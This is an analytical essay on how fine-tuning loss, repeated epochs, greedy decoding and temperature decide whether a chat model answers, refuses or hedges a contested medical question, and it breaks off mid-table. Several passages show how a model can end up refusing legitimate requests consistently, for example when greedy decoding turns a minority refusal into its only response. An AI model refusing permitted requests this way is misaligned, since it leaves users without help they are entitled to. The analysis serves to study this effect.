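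This evidence is weaker than it looks. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, as Klypa and Cherednichenko acknowledge, so a model that minimises it does not reproduce the proportions in the data. If two responses have true shares of 70% and 30%, for example, the expected focal loss with γ = 1 is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of about 62% and 38%. Focal loss would therefore add variety even to a model that had matched its data perfectly. The comparison with the pretrained model is also ambiguous, because the Alpaca responses may themselves be more uniform than the text a pretrained model produces. Fine-tuning clearly narrowed these models' output, but showing that it made the output narrower than the training data would require comparing the two directly.

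Small samples give a firmer theoretical reason to expect rare styles to go missing. Robotics researchers call training on demonstrations behavioural cloning, and SFT does this with text. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) study an idealised version in which the model's probability for an action is its observed frequency in that situation. An action that the demonstrator would sometimes take, but that does not occur in the data, gets probability zero. They prove that for any ε up to 1/8 there are tasks where, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, the probability is at least one half that no policy limited to the cloned model's actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's performance. Later reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts cannot repair this, because the model never tries the missing action.

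The paper's remedy is to allow for uncertainty about the demonstrator. The simplest version adds one to the count of every action before computing the frequencies, then blends the result with the ordinary cloned model. If hedging is one of three possible styles and none of the ten annotators who answered a question used it, the adjusted count gives it a probability of 1/13, or about 8%, before blending. The paper's experiments are all on robot control. A language model is less brittle than the idealised version because it gives every token some probability and generalises from similar prompts, so it can still produce a style that is missing from the answers to one question.

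Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about coverage, meaning that the model gives enough probability to the responses in the data distribution. They prove that coverage can improve faster with more data than cross-entropy does. Their simplest example has two possible responses, one of them rare. If the rare response never appears in the sample, the fitted model gives it zero probability and the KL divergence is infinite, even though the model is wrong only about the small fraction of cases in which that response would have come up. Wagenmaker and colleagues regard the two results as complementary, since cloning can still miss actions when there are few demonstrations. In an experiment on a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues also found that coverage sometimes got worse with further training, even as the divergence kept falling.

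This matters more for rare answer styles. With 50 relevant demonstrations, a style with a 2% share has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of being absent from the data, and if it is absent, the model may hardly ever produce it. A style with a 20% share, like hedging in the example, is absent from about one in 70,000 such datasets.

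## How little loss separates a consistent model from an inconsistent one

A model that responds to the ibuprofen question in the same style every time can't fit the demonstrations as well as a matching model (one that uses each style as often as the annotators do), because any departure from the annotators' shares raises the loss. A model that gave refusals a probability of zero would have an infinite loss, because 30% of the annotators' responses are refusals.

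But a model can be consistent in practice by making refusals rare rather than impossible. This adds less loss than the differences in loss that developers routinely ignore.

### The cost of committing to one style

A committed model gives nearly all its probability on a contested prompt to one style. Take one that answers the ibuprofen question directly with probability 0.90, and refuses or hedges with probability 0.05 each. Assume that it predicts the wording within each style exactly as well as the matching model, so that the two differ only in their choice of style. The expected loss from that choice, per response, is

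matching model: −(0.50 log 0.50 + 0.30 log 0.30 + 0.20 log 0.20) = 1.030 nats

committed model: −(0.50 log 0.90 + 0.30 log 0.05 + 0.20 log 0.05) = 1.551 nats

The average loss gap between the consistent and inconsistent models is 0.521 nats. The consistent model's loss is 0.59 nats lower on each direct answer, but 1.79 nats higher on each refusal and 1.39 nats higher on each hedge.

Training software usually reports the loss per token, averaged over the whole dataset. If responses average 200 tokens, the gap on contested prompts is 0.0026 nats per token. If only 5% of prompts are contested, the gap over the whole dataset is 0.00013 nats per token. The 5% is an illustrative guess, but the gap is proportional to the share of contested prompts, so even at 20% it would be about 0.0005.

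The table repeats the calculation for stronger and weaker commitment to answering directly, with refusing and hedging sharing the remaining probability equally.

| Probability of a direct answer | Chance that two tries differ in style | Extra loss per contested response | Extra loss per token, 5% of prompts contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (matching model) | 62% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 34% | 0.233 | 0.00006 |
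| 0.90 | 18.5% | 0.521 | 0.00013 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 1.625 | 0.00041 |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 2.771 | 0.00069 |

The loss goes to infinity as the other two styles disappear, but very slowly. Making them ten times rarer adds about 1.15 nats per contested response, or 0.0003 nats per token over the dataset. If a user asked the model in the last row the same thing twice, both responses would have the same style 499 times out of 500, and the model's average loss per token over the dataset would still be within a thousandth of a nat of the minimum.

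A model that commits to the annotators' most common style has a lower loss, but again not by much. The loss per contested response would be 1.10 nats higher than the matching model's for a model that refused with probability 0.90, and 1.39 nats higher for one that hedged with probability 0.90. Averaged over the dataset, each difference is about 0.0003 nats per token.

Small departures from the annotators' shares barely increase the loss, because the divergence grows with the square of a small error. If the model answers directly 55% of the time instead of 50%, and reduces the other two styles in proportion, its loss rises by 0.005 nats per contested response, or about a millionth of a nat per token. In theory, the loss is lowest at exactly 50%, but a real training run is unlikely to find that minimum so precisely.

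### Differences in loss that developers ignore

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared nearly a thousand fine-tuning runs on data from four customer tasks, changing one setting at a time. Responses in two of the tasks averaged between 129 and 219 tokens, so 200 is a realistic length. Responses in the other two averaged about 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which would make the gap per token even smaller.

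They first asked how to set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. They call the range of learning rates that bring the held-out loss within 0.01 nats of the best a "basin", and they recommend one default rate for every model they tested because it keeps the loss within that margin. The committed model's loss gap of 0.0026 nats would fall within the basin even if every prompt in the dataset were contested.

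O'Neill and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for most of their runs. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, called an adapter, whose size depends on its rank. Halving the rank from 64 to 32 raised the loss by at most 0.003 nats, and they suggest rank 32 as the setting that uses fewer resources. Doubling the rank to 128 lowered the loss by 0.0004 to 0.0008 nats in three cases out of four, which they consider too little to justify the larger adapter. Even that improvement is at least three times the 0.00013-nat gap between the committed model and the matching one.

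They also tested whether loss is a good guide to quality. They had GPT-5.5 grade 220 runs of two 8-billion-parameter models, using each run's outputs on 200 test prompts from its task. When they held the model, the task and the choice of LoRA or full fine-tuning fixed, runs with lower loss tended to score higher. The Spearman rank correlation, which would be −1 if the run with the lower loss always scored higher, was between −0.38 and −0.88. Choosing a learning rate by held-out loss is therefore reasonable. But the correlation was close to zero in two subgroups where the runs spanned only a narrow range of loss, and a developer comparing a committed model with a matching one is also comparing losses that are close together.

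The relationship also did not hold across model families. Before fine-tuning, Meta's Llama models had lower loss than Alibaba's Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks, yet they received lower scores from the judge.

These correlations come from unusually clean data. A model drafted each training response, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. O'Neill and colleagues describe the result as "free of contradictory gold answers or label noise", so it contains little of the disagreement that makes a prompt contested. With mixed annotators, the correlation could well be weaker, because the loss would be lowest for a model that reproduces each style in proportion to its share of the data, while a judge with firm views about refusals would presumably prefer a model that sticks to the right style.

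In one of their experiments, they trained the same model with two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights. The newer one, Muon, reached a loss at most 0.012 nats lower than that of AdamW, the standard one, and the judge rated the two sets of models about equally on the tasks. On IFEval, a general test of following explicit instructions, the Muon models scored higher in all four cases, by 0.09 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Each optimiser was run only once per task, but the difference in behaviour is much larger than the difference in loss would suggest.

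### Measuring the gap on contested prompts

Cross-entropy is still sensitive to style. Half a nat per response is a large difference, and a developer who scores both models only on contested prompts will find it quickly.

If the two models are identical except in their style shares, the difference in loss on a single response takes one of three values: −0.59 for a direct answer, 1.79 for a refusal and 1.39 for a hedge. Its mean is 0.521 and its standard deviation is 1.12. The standard error after n responses is 1.12/√n, so the mean is two standard errors from zero when

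n = (2 × 1.12 / 0.521)² ≈ 19

With 19 held-out responses, the measured gap would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because sampling error can go either way. About 37 responses would raise the chance to 80%.

Real models also differ in how well they predict the rest of the text. Suppose these differences average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 nats per response. The developer would then need 78 responses to contested prompts to isolate the effect of style. They would need about 24,000 if the responses came from the whole dataset, where 5% are to contested prompts. If one model were also slightly better at ordinary text, no number of responses from the whole dataset would be enough.

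Held-out sets are often far smaller than that. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tunes models to find a wider range of solutions to programming problems. It holds out 10% of the problems to decide when to stop training, which for one benchmark is 16 problems. That may be enough for this purpose, but if 5% of a chat developer's prompts were contested, a set of 16 would contain less than one contested prompt on average.

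Scoring only the first word of each response removes most of the noise. In the running example, 0.514 of the 0.521 nats come from the first word and the other 0.007 from the second, where "I'm" continues with "sorry" or "not". About 19 responses are then enough again, however much the models differ in their later wording. Finding the contested prompts is harder, because a dataset with one response per prompt doesn't identify them. A developer would have to send some borderline prompts to several annotators each, which is not expensive for a few dozen prompts.

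### Small gains elsewhere in the text

A committed model can offset its higher loss on contested prompts by predicting slightly better everywhere else. In the example, an improvement of 0.00013 nats per token is enough. When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of training examples from 5,000 to 15,000, the held-out loss fell by about 20% on one task and 8% on another. By their fitted curves, even the 8% drop is at least 0.03 nats per token, more than 200 times the improvement needed in the example. A model trained on somewhat more data could therefore be strongly committed and still have a clearly lower loss than a matching model trained on less.

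This explains why a low loss doesn't rule out commitment, but not why a model would become committed. A model with the same better predictions and matching shares would have an even lower loss, and every refusal in the training data pushes a committed model in that direction. The cause has to be something else, such as a later training stage whose objective favours commitment, or a preference the model had before fine-tuning.

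Fine-tuning may leave such a preference partly in place. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that fine-tuning stops short of the theoretical optimum because it makes a limited number of noisy updates. In survey experiments by Suh and colleagues, however, fine-tuning largely undid a chat model's preference for one particular letter. Each answer in those experiments was a single letter, so nearly all the training signal concerned the choice between answers. In a demonstration of 200 tokens, only the first one or two concern the choice of style, and most demonstrations are not for contested prompts. The pull towards the annotators' shares is probably weaker with such demonstrations, though an experiment would have to show by how much.

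### Prompts that reveal who answered

When a prompt's wording hints at who the annotator was, a model that uses the hints has lower loss and may also respond more consistently to each prompt.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) is the classic demonstration that models learn such clues. Geva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on three language-understanding datasets for which they knew who had written each example. A few annotators had written most of the material, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. When they added an annotator identifier to each input, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs. On CommonsenseQA it rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.12).

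They then trained BERT to identify the annotator from the text alone. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA annotators and 0.8 for the most prolific OpenBookQA annotator. On MNLI, which had 380 annotators, it scored below 0.5.

These annotators had written much of the model's input, which makes them easier to recognise than annotators who only respond to other people's prompts. Some chat annotators also write prompts. Meta's annotators wrote their own, and Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to write prompts for the first InstructGPT models because few GPT-3 users were submitting instructions at the time. An annotator's habits of phrasing could then appear in the prompts and predict the style of the responses.

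Suppose half the questions about alcohol and painkillers have casual wording and half have formal wording. Annotators answer 80% of the casual questions directly, refuse 10% and hedge on 10%, while for the formal questions they answer 20% directly, refuse 50% and hedge on 30%. The averages are still 50%, 30% and 20%. A model that ignores the wording has a style loss of 1.030 nats per response. A model that learns both sets of percentages averages 0.834 nats, and it is fairly close to committed on casual questions, since it answers 80% of them directly.

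The clue may be useless for actual users, who are not the annotators. Geva and colleagues found a related failure when they tested BERT on OpenBookQA examples from annotators absent from its training data. Its accuracy for five groups of these annotators was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random splits of the same size. The equivalent in a chat model would be refusing a user's requests because they write like a cautious annotator.

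### Repeated passes over the same responses

A model that memorises the single response to each training prompt becomes certain of that response's style, and some of that certainty may carry over to new prompts.

In line with this, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's held-out loss began to rise after the first epoch, but that training for longer improved both human preference ratings and the scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which output labelers would prefer. They therefore selected their fine-tuned models by reward-model score instead of by loss. They report this finding in one sentence of their methods section, without figures. It also concerns the quality of individual outputs, and someone rating one output can't tell whether a second try would have a different style.

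O'Neill and colleagues studied the same question in 2026 with separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples. The held-out loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch and then rose in every case, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The judged quality of the outputs did not fall as the loss rose, and on some runs it improved through all eight epochs. This agrees with OpenAI's experience, but in about half the cases the models lost some of their general ability to follow instructions. In the steepest decline, the IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

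They conclude that task quality doesn't reliably improve after about two epochs, and they recommend adding new examples rather than repeating old ones. Training on 10,000 different examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered the held-out loss in all twelve comparisons, by 16% on average.

The two results may differ because of the data. OpenAI's demonstrations came from about 40 people with different habits, so InstructGPT's outputs could have become less erratic as the model became more certain, and raters might well have liked that. The 2026 datasets had little inconsistency to remove. This is speculation, since neither team measured how much the models' responses varied from one try to the next.

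*Hyperfitting* is an extreme version of the same procedure. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, trained several models for 20 epochs on just 2,000 passages of fiction, until the training loss was almost zero. On text it had not seen, the average probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to its top token rose from 48% to 74%, and its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 13 to 103. Even so, with greedy decoding, readers rated its longer continuations as equal to or better than the original author's in 43% of comparisons, up from 26% before this training.

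So repetition can produce a model that is much more certain on new text, but its held-out loss is also much higher. The rise in perplexity corresponds to about 2.1 nats per token, hundreds of times the gap between the matching and committed models, because the hyperfitted model is overconfident about nearly every word as well as about any choice of style. A developer who selects models by held-out loss would reject it, but one who selects by human ratings, as OpenAI in effect did, might keep it.

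It is also hard to predict what such a model will become certain of. Carlsson and colleagues retrained a model on the same data in a different order, and the new model's top token differed from the old one's about 30% of the time. Swapping just two of the 2,000 passages was enough to cause this. If answer styles behave the same way, two training runs on the same demonstrations could produce one model that refuses the ibuprofen question and another that answers it.

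The extra certainty also doesn't always go to the token that was already most likely. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, compared a hyperfitted model with the original after sharpening the original's probabilities to the same average entropy, which leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. The two models' top tokens matched at only 57% of steps, and the hyperfitted model's text was far less repetitive. By analogy, a model trained for too many passes over its data may consistently use a style that is not the annotators' most common one. However, both papers study the continuation of ordinary prose, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on refusals.

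Later checkpoints don't always perform better. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, the held-out loss on one programming benchmark was 0.409 after one epoch, 0.389 after two, 0.444 after three and 0.501 after five. The model solved 95.7% of problems at least once in 100 tries after one epoch, 96.3% after two and 95.5% after three. These differences are tiny, but they give a developer who wants variety no reason to train past the point of lowest loss.

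### Repeating a question and rewording it

A user can find a model inconsistent by sending the same prompt again in a new chat or by asking the same question in other words. A model that is consistent when a prompt is repeated may still be inconsistent when the question is reworded, and the routes to commitment described above differ in which kind of consistency they produce.

Suppose an overtrained model commits to one style for each wording of a question, but more or less arbitrarily. The most likely style is a direct answer for half of all wordings, a refusal for 30% and a hedge for 20%. That style has probability 0.90, and the other two have probability 0.05 each. The table compares this model with the three others from this section. In the last column, the user rewords a casual question as a formal one.

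| Model | Style loss relative to matching model, nats per contested response | Styles differ when the user repeats the prompt | Styles differ when the user rewords it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, ignores wording | 0 | 62% | 62% |
| Committed to direct answers | +0.521 | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Commits arbitrarily for each wording | +0.868 | 18.5% | 63% |
| Matches annotators for casual and formal wording separately | −0.195 | 48% | 76% |

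The model in the last row has the lowest loss of the four. It is more consistent than the plain matching model when the user repeats a question, but less consistent when the user rewords it. In the last two models, some of the variation between tries has become variation between wordings. A user who never repeats a question word for word would notice no improvement. Greedy decoding makes any model consistent on repeated prompts, but it wouldn't help this user much either.

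Neither Carlsson and colleagues nor O'Neill and colleagues tested reworded prompts, so it is unclear which kind of consistency repeated passes would produce in a chat model. Counting refusals over a large set of contested prompts would not settle this, because the arbitrary model in the third row refuses 30.5% of them, almost exactly the annotators' 30%, even though it nearly always responds to any one wording in the same style. A developer has to send each prompt several times to distinguish this model from a matching model, and also send several wordings of each question to distinguish it from a model that has settled on one style overall.

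## The mean, the most common style and the most probable text

People may expect a model trained on many annotators to give the typical response, which could mean an average of the annotators' responses, the style they chose most often, or the single text with the highest probability. These can differ completely. Text has no useful average. In the ibuprofen example, the most common style is a direct answer, but a matching model that always takes the most probable next word refuses every time.

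### Averages under squared error

Some models do average their demonstrations. Take a driving model that outputs one number, the steering angle, and learns by minimising the squared difference between that number and the angle a human driver chose. A fallen tree blocks the middle of the road. Half the drivers steer 20 degrees to the left, and half steer 20 degrees to the right. If the model outputs the angle a, its expected loss is

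½(a + 20)² + ½(a − 20)² = a² + 400

The loss is lowest at a = 0, so the model drives straight into the tree, which none of the drivers did. Copying either group would avoid the tree but double the loss, from 400 to 800. For any set of demonstrations, the expected squared error equals their variance plus the squared distance between a and their mean, so the mean always minimizes it. If 60% of the drivers had gone left, the model would steer 4 degrees left and probably still hit the tree.

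A developer could instead divide the angles into bins and train the model with cross-entropy to predict the bin. The best model would then give a probability of 0.5 to each of the two bins that the drivers used, and zero to the bin for straight ahead. If it sampled one bin per obstacle and kept to it, it would pass the tree on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, which is inconsistent but safe.

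A log loss prevents averaging only if the model can represent two separate peaks, as the binned version can. Squared error is itself a log loss, up to constants, for a model that predicts a bell curve of fixed width. A bell curve has only one peak, and the loss is lowest when that peak is between the two groups.

A language model works like the binned version, with tokens as the bins. The lowest-loss model averages the annotators' probabilities for each token, but this doesn't blend their words, because no token lies halfway between "I'm" and "Yes".

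The matching model hedges 20% of the time because annotators did, not because it blends direct answers with refusals. A hedge can look like such a blend because it gives the information and also warns the user, as a refusal does. If the developer deleted every hedge from the data, the remaining demonstrations would be 62.5% direct answers and 37.5% refusals, and a model that matched them would never hedge. A real model might still hedge occasionally, having learned to from its pretraining text or from demonstrations on other subjects.

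### The most common style

In the example, the most common style is a direct answer, with a 50% share. A model that always answered directly would match a randomly chosen annotator's style 50% of the time, the highest rate any policy can reach. Sampling from the matching model would do so 38% of the time, and always refusing 30%.

Choosing the most common item is the best policy under 0–1 loss, which counts every mismatch, however small, as one error. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that this loss makes little sense for whole texts, because it treats a good paraphrase as no better than nonsense. The loss is much more reasonable for choosing among three answer styles.

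Aboulalaâ also defends sampling, arguing that if a continuation is correct in 45% of contexts, a model is right to write it 45% of the time. That is a good argument if the contexts differ in ways the model can't see, but for the ibuprofen question only the annotator changes. A 30% refusal rate reproduces a disagreement between annotators, and the user who gets the refusal may have the same needs as the one who gets the answer.

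To find the most common style, a developer has to add up the probabilities of all the texts in each style. Ordinary decoding doesn't do this, because the software picks tokens without any information about styles. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, writes the general problem as an inequality:

argmax_a P(A(X) = a) ≠ A(argmax_x P(X = x))

Here X is a random text from the model, and A(x) is any attribute of a text x, such as its length or style. The left side is the most common value of the attribute, which can differ from the right side, the attribute's value for the single most probable text.

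Yoshida illustrates this with 100 flips of a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. The most likely number of heads is 60, and the number falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time. Yet the single most probable sequence is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100. Like the sequences with 60 heads, direct answers are common as a group but individually improbable.

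### Greedy decoding in the running example

Greedy decoding first picks "I'm", which has a probability of 0.40, while each word that opens a direct answer has a probability of only 0.05. It then picks "sorry", which follows "I'm" with probability 0.75. Every response that begins with "I'm sorry" is a refusal, so the model refuses every time, even though half the annotators' responses were direct answers and only 30% were refusals.

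The model's probabilities are exactly right throughout. The direct answers lose because their probability is divided among different wordings, just as ten similar candidates can lose an election by splitting half the vote. Hedges that begin "I'm not a doctor" also favor the refusals, because they add 0.10 to the probability of "I'm", but at the next step "sorry" is more probable than "not".

Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily find the most probable text either, since choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always maximise the product of the probabilities. A small change to the example makes all three results different. Suppose refusals continue in ten equally likely ways after "I'm sorry", and each of the ten direct openings leads to just one text. Suppose also that the hedges beginning with "It" are all identical, while those beginning with "I'm not" vary in wording.

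| Selection | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Most common style | Answering directly | 0.50 for the whole style |
| Greedy decoding | A refusal | 0.03 for that text |
| Most probable text | The hedge beginning with "It" | 0.10 for that text |

### How a minority style can include the most probable text

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give the general account. MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the usual name for decoding that searches for the single most probable text. Suppose a prompt has N good responses, all equally likely, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead, also equally likely. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly gives each good text a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad text a probability of ε/10. A bad text is therefore the most probable one if

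ε > 10 / (N + 10)

For a short sentence with 20 valid translations, bad examples would have to make up more than a third of the data for a bad text to be the most probable output. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which an author might write in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, the threshold is 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's most probable output would be a bad text, even though sampling from the model would produce a bad text only about once in a trillion tries.

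The calculation depends on how uniform each group of texts is, and the quality of the texts makes no difference. It therefore applies equally to refusals that annotators had good reasons to write. Suppose the refusals have k equally likely wordings and the direct answers have m. Leaving hedges aside, the most probable text is a refusal if

0.30 / k > 0.50 / m

which means that m is more than about 1.67 times k. With three stock refusals, six wordings of the direct answer are enough. So if the two styles were equally varied at first, one extra choice between two equally likely phrasings in the direct answers would make a refusal the most probable text. Longer answers usually contain many such choices.

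Yoshida's thesis applies the same reasoning to a chatbot asked to write a sonnet. If a sonnet has about 100 words and each word allows two good choices, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ good sonnets. The response "I can't" is then more probable than any one of them, unless training has pushed the probability of that response below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Yoshida doubts that training on human ratings could do this, because raters sometimes misread a response or enter the wrong score.

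Searching for the most probable text can also remove faults. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten mistakes on average, but the most probable story has none, because the correct spelling of each word is the most likely one. Greedy decoding may similarly remove careless annotators' scattered errors, but it may also make a minority's stock refusal the model's only response.

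### Earlier evidence from machine translation

Researchers first noticed this problem in translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) devised an exact search for the most probable translation. Adding a word to a text can only lower its probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran the search on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German model, and for 51.8% of them the most probable translation was empty.

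Neither greedy decoding nor beam search, which extends several partial texts at once, produced an empty translation. Greedy decoding missed the most probable text for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search with ten partial texts missed it for 57.7%. Yet both scored far higher than exact search, which always finds that text, on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. Greedy decoding scored 29.3, beam search 30.3 and exact search 2.1. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model itself had a serious fault.

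Eikema and Aziz (2020) blamed the decoding rule instead in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*. They found that samples from translation models resembled human translations fairly closely in length and word statistics, while beam search usually produced shorter texts. The models also spread probability very widely over possible translations. On held-out sentences, 1,000 samples together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the languages. They therefore called the most probable translation "essentially arbitrary".

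Eikema and Aziz recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples many texts and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. On the ibuprofen question, this rule could bring back the compromise that cross-entropy avoids. If two responses in the same style have similarity 1, a refusal and a direct answer have similarity 0, and a hedge has similarity s to either, then a hedge scores 0.20 + 0.80s and a direct answer scores 0.50 + 0.20s. When s is above 0.5, the rule picks a hedge, although only 20% of the annotators' responses were hedges.

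Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, tested when the most probable text is a good choice by comparing translation with grammar correction, where a sentence usually has few acceptable corrections. In grammar correction, the most probable text had an average probability of about 40%, and beam search always found it when keeping more than ten partial texts. In translation, beam search missed it for over 20% of sentences even when keeping 500. Keeping more partial texts made the translations worse but did not harm the corrections. The most probable text is therefore a reasonable choice only when there are few valid outputs.

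Yoshida and colleagues later offered an explanation that fits these results without assuming a faulty model. In a Chinese–English translation model, longer sentences more often had an empty text as their most probable translation. The probability of an empty translation fell with length, but the probability of each valid translation fell faster because more of them shared the rest. This explanation requires some empty translations in the training data, and real data contains them. Yoshida's thesis reports that in the German–English part of Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament proceedings, about 0.39% of the 1.9 million pairs match a German text with an empty English one. At that rate, if translating a sentence involves more than eight two-way choices, no single good translation is as probable as the empty one.

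Yoshida and colleagues also argued against abandoning the search for probable texts. When they restricted the exact search to translations of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant, as long as the length allowed a complete sentence. The restriction removed one kind of uniform bad output, and that was enough to find good ones. Yoshida's thesis suggests doing the equivalent for a chatbot by looking for the most probable response among those that attempt to answer.

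Their searches on general language models give the closest evidence about chat assistants. For 1,000 instructions from a public dataset, they found the exact most probable response of three 7-billion-parameter models. This response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with the pretrained LLaMA model, and for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. For another 46 instructions, Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder meaning "no output". The instructions with empty results were generally more open-ended, as the theory predicts. However, these are small models from 2023, and an empty response is a different failure from a refusal.

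The translation results don't prove that the models were free of error. Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021), in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, note that the training data for Stahlberg and Byrne's models contained no empty translations. Yoshida answers that the data did contain truncated translations, such as "And" for a whole German phrase, from which a model could reasonably generalise to empty ones. That generalisation would still be wrong if the true data had no empty texts.

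Kulikov and colleagues built an artificial language of seven tokens, with at most ten tokens per text, so that they could compute every probability exactly. They found that the most probable texts of the true distribution could get lost during data collection, training or decoding. If a model refuses the ibuprofen question under greedy decoding, it may therefore match the annotators and lose the direct answers only in decoding, or it may have learned too high a probability of refusing. Sampling distinguishes the two, because well over 30% of the samples are refusals only in the second case.

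The most probable whole text matters less for chat services now. Aboulalaâ writes that by 2026 beam search had disappeared from conversational systems. The greedy path still matters, because users get it at temperature zero.

### When direct answers share an opening

Greedy decoding produces a refusal in the running example because the direct answers begin in ten different ways. If they all began with "Yes", that word would have a probability of 0.50, and greedy decoding would always produce a direct answer. The table shows the cases between these two, with the refusals and hedges unchanged.

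| Direct answers beginning with "Yes" | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "I'm" | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (running example) | 0.05 | 0.40 | Refuses |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.40 | Refuses |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.40 | Answers directly |

The change comes at 80%. In the middle row, "Yes" is more probable than all the refusals together (0.30), but it is still less probable than "I'm" as an opening, because some hedges also begin with "I'm". If those hedges had begun with other words, 60% would have been enough.

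The even spread over ten openings is probably unrealistic for this yes-or-no question, since many people would begin with "Yes". Direct answers begin differently from one subject to another, but greedy decoding depends only on how much they vary for a single prompt. Even for an open-ended prompt, they may vary little. In July 2023, Yoshida sampled 20 responses from GPT-4 to a request for a sonnet about language processing, and 18 of them began with "Upon". Yoshida concedes that searching for probable texts might work well on models with such uniform output. This is one prompt and an old model, but it shows that refusals don't necessarily begin more uniformly than direct answers.

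When two first words are almost equally probable, a small error can change which one greedy decoding picks. If "Yes" should have a probability of 0.42 and "I'm" 0.40, but the trained model swaps them, the expected loss on that prompt rises by only about 0.001 nats. Yet under greedy decoding, the model now refuses every time instead of answering every time.

To tell which case holds, a developer needs the model's style shares and its opening probabilities for the same contested prompt. The developer can estimate the shares by sampling 200 responses at temperature 1, with no tokens excluded from sampling, and labelling their styles. For a 50% share, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points. The opening probabilities come directly from the model. The first token may not settle the style, so the developer may have to follow the greedy path until a later token does. For instance,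 if the tokenizer splits "I'm" in two, the token "I" could also begin a direct answer such as "I'd take one with food".

If the greedy response has the same style as most of the samples, the majority style's openings are concentrated enough for greedy decoding to select one. If it doesn't, grouping the samples by opening shows whether the majority style's probability is split among several openings, as in the running example. The developer would have to repeat this over many contested prompts, since openings depend on the question. Stahlberg and colleagues compared tasks by dividing the average edit distance between valid outputs by their average length. Computing this measure separately for each style could also show whether refusals are more uniform than direct answers.

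Testing with greedy decoding alone would not reveal the difference. A matching model that refuses the ibuprofen question in 30% of samples and a committed model that refuses it in 99% would both refuse it every time under greedy decoding.

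## How temperature changes the style users see

Greedy decoding and sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities are two settings of the same parameter, temperature. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, describes temperature as the "amount of randomness injected into the response". It gives a range of 0 to 1 with a default of 1, and recommends values near 0 for analytical questions and near 1 for creative work.

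Temperature doesn't change which single token is most likely, but it can change which answer style is most common. Lowering it can make a model that usually answers a question about ibuprofen usually refuse instead, with no change to the annotators, the data or the trained model.

### The formula

At temperature T, the software replaces each next-token probability p(v) with

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

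where the sum runs over every token u that could come next. In practice the software divides the logits by T before converting them into probabilities, which has the same effect. The idea is older than language models. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, credit it to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues.

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. At T = 1.5 it becomes only about 1.6 times as probable. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software uses greedy decoding at that setting.

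Temperature can't change how the tokens rank by probability at a single step, because raising two probabilities to the same positive power keeps the larger one larger. When Jo used the human answers to choose the best temperature for each of the survey questions, the mean distance between model and respondents halved. It could not reach zero, partly because the model had ranked some of the answers wrongly, which no temperature can fix.

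But a style can have several openings, so the order of the styles can change while the order of the tokens stays fixed.

### One opening for each style

Suppose every direct answer begins with "Yes", every refusal with "Sorry" and every hedge with "It". The probabilities of the first word then equal the style shares, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares these probabilities, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and divides each by their sum, 0.38. The results are 66%, 24% and 11% after rounding.

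| Temperature | Answering directly | Refusing | Hedging | Chance that two tries differ in style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
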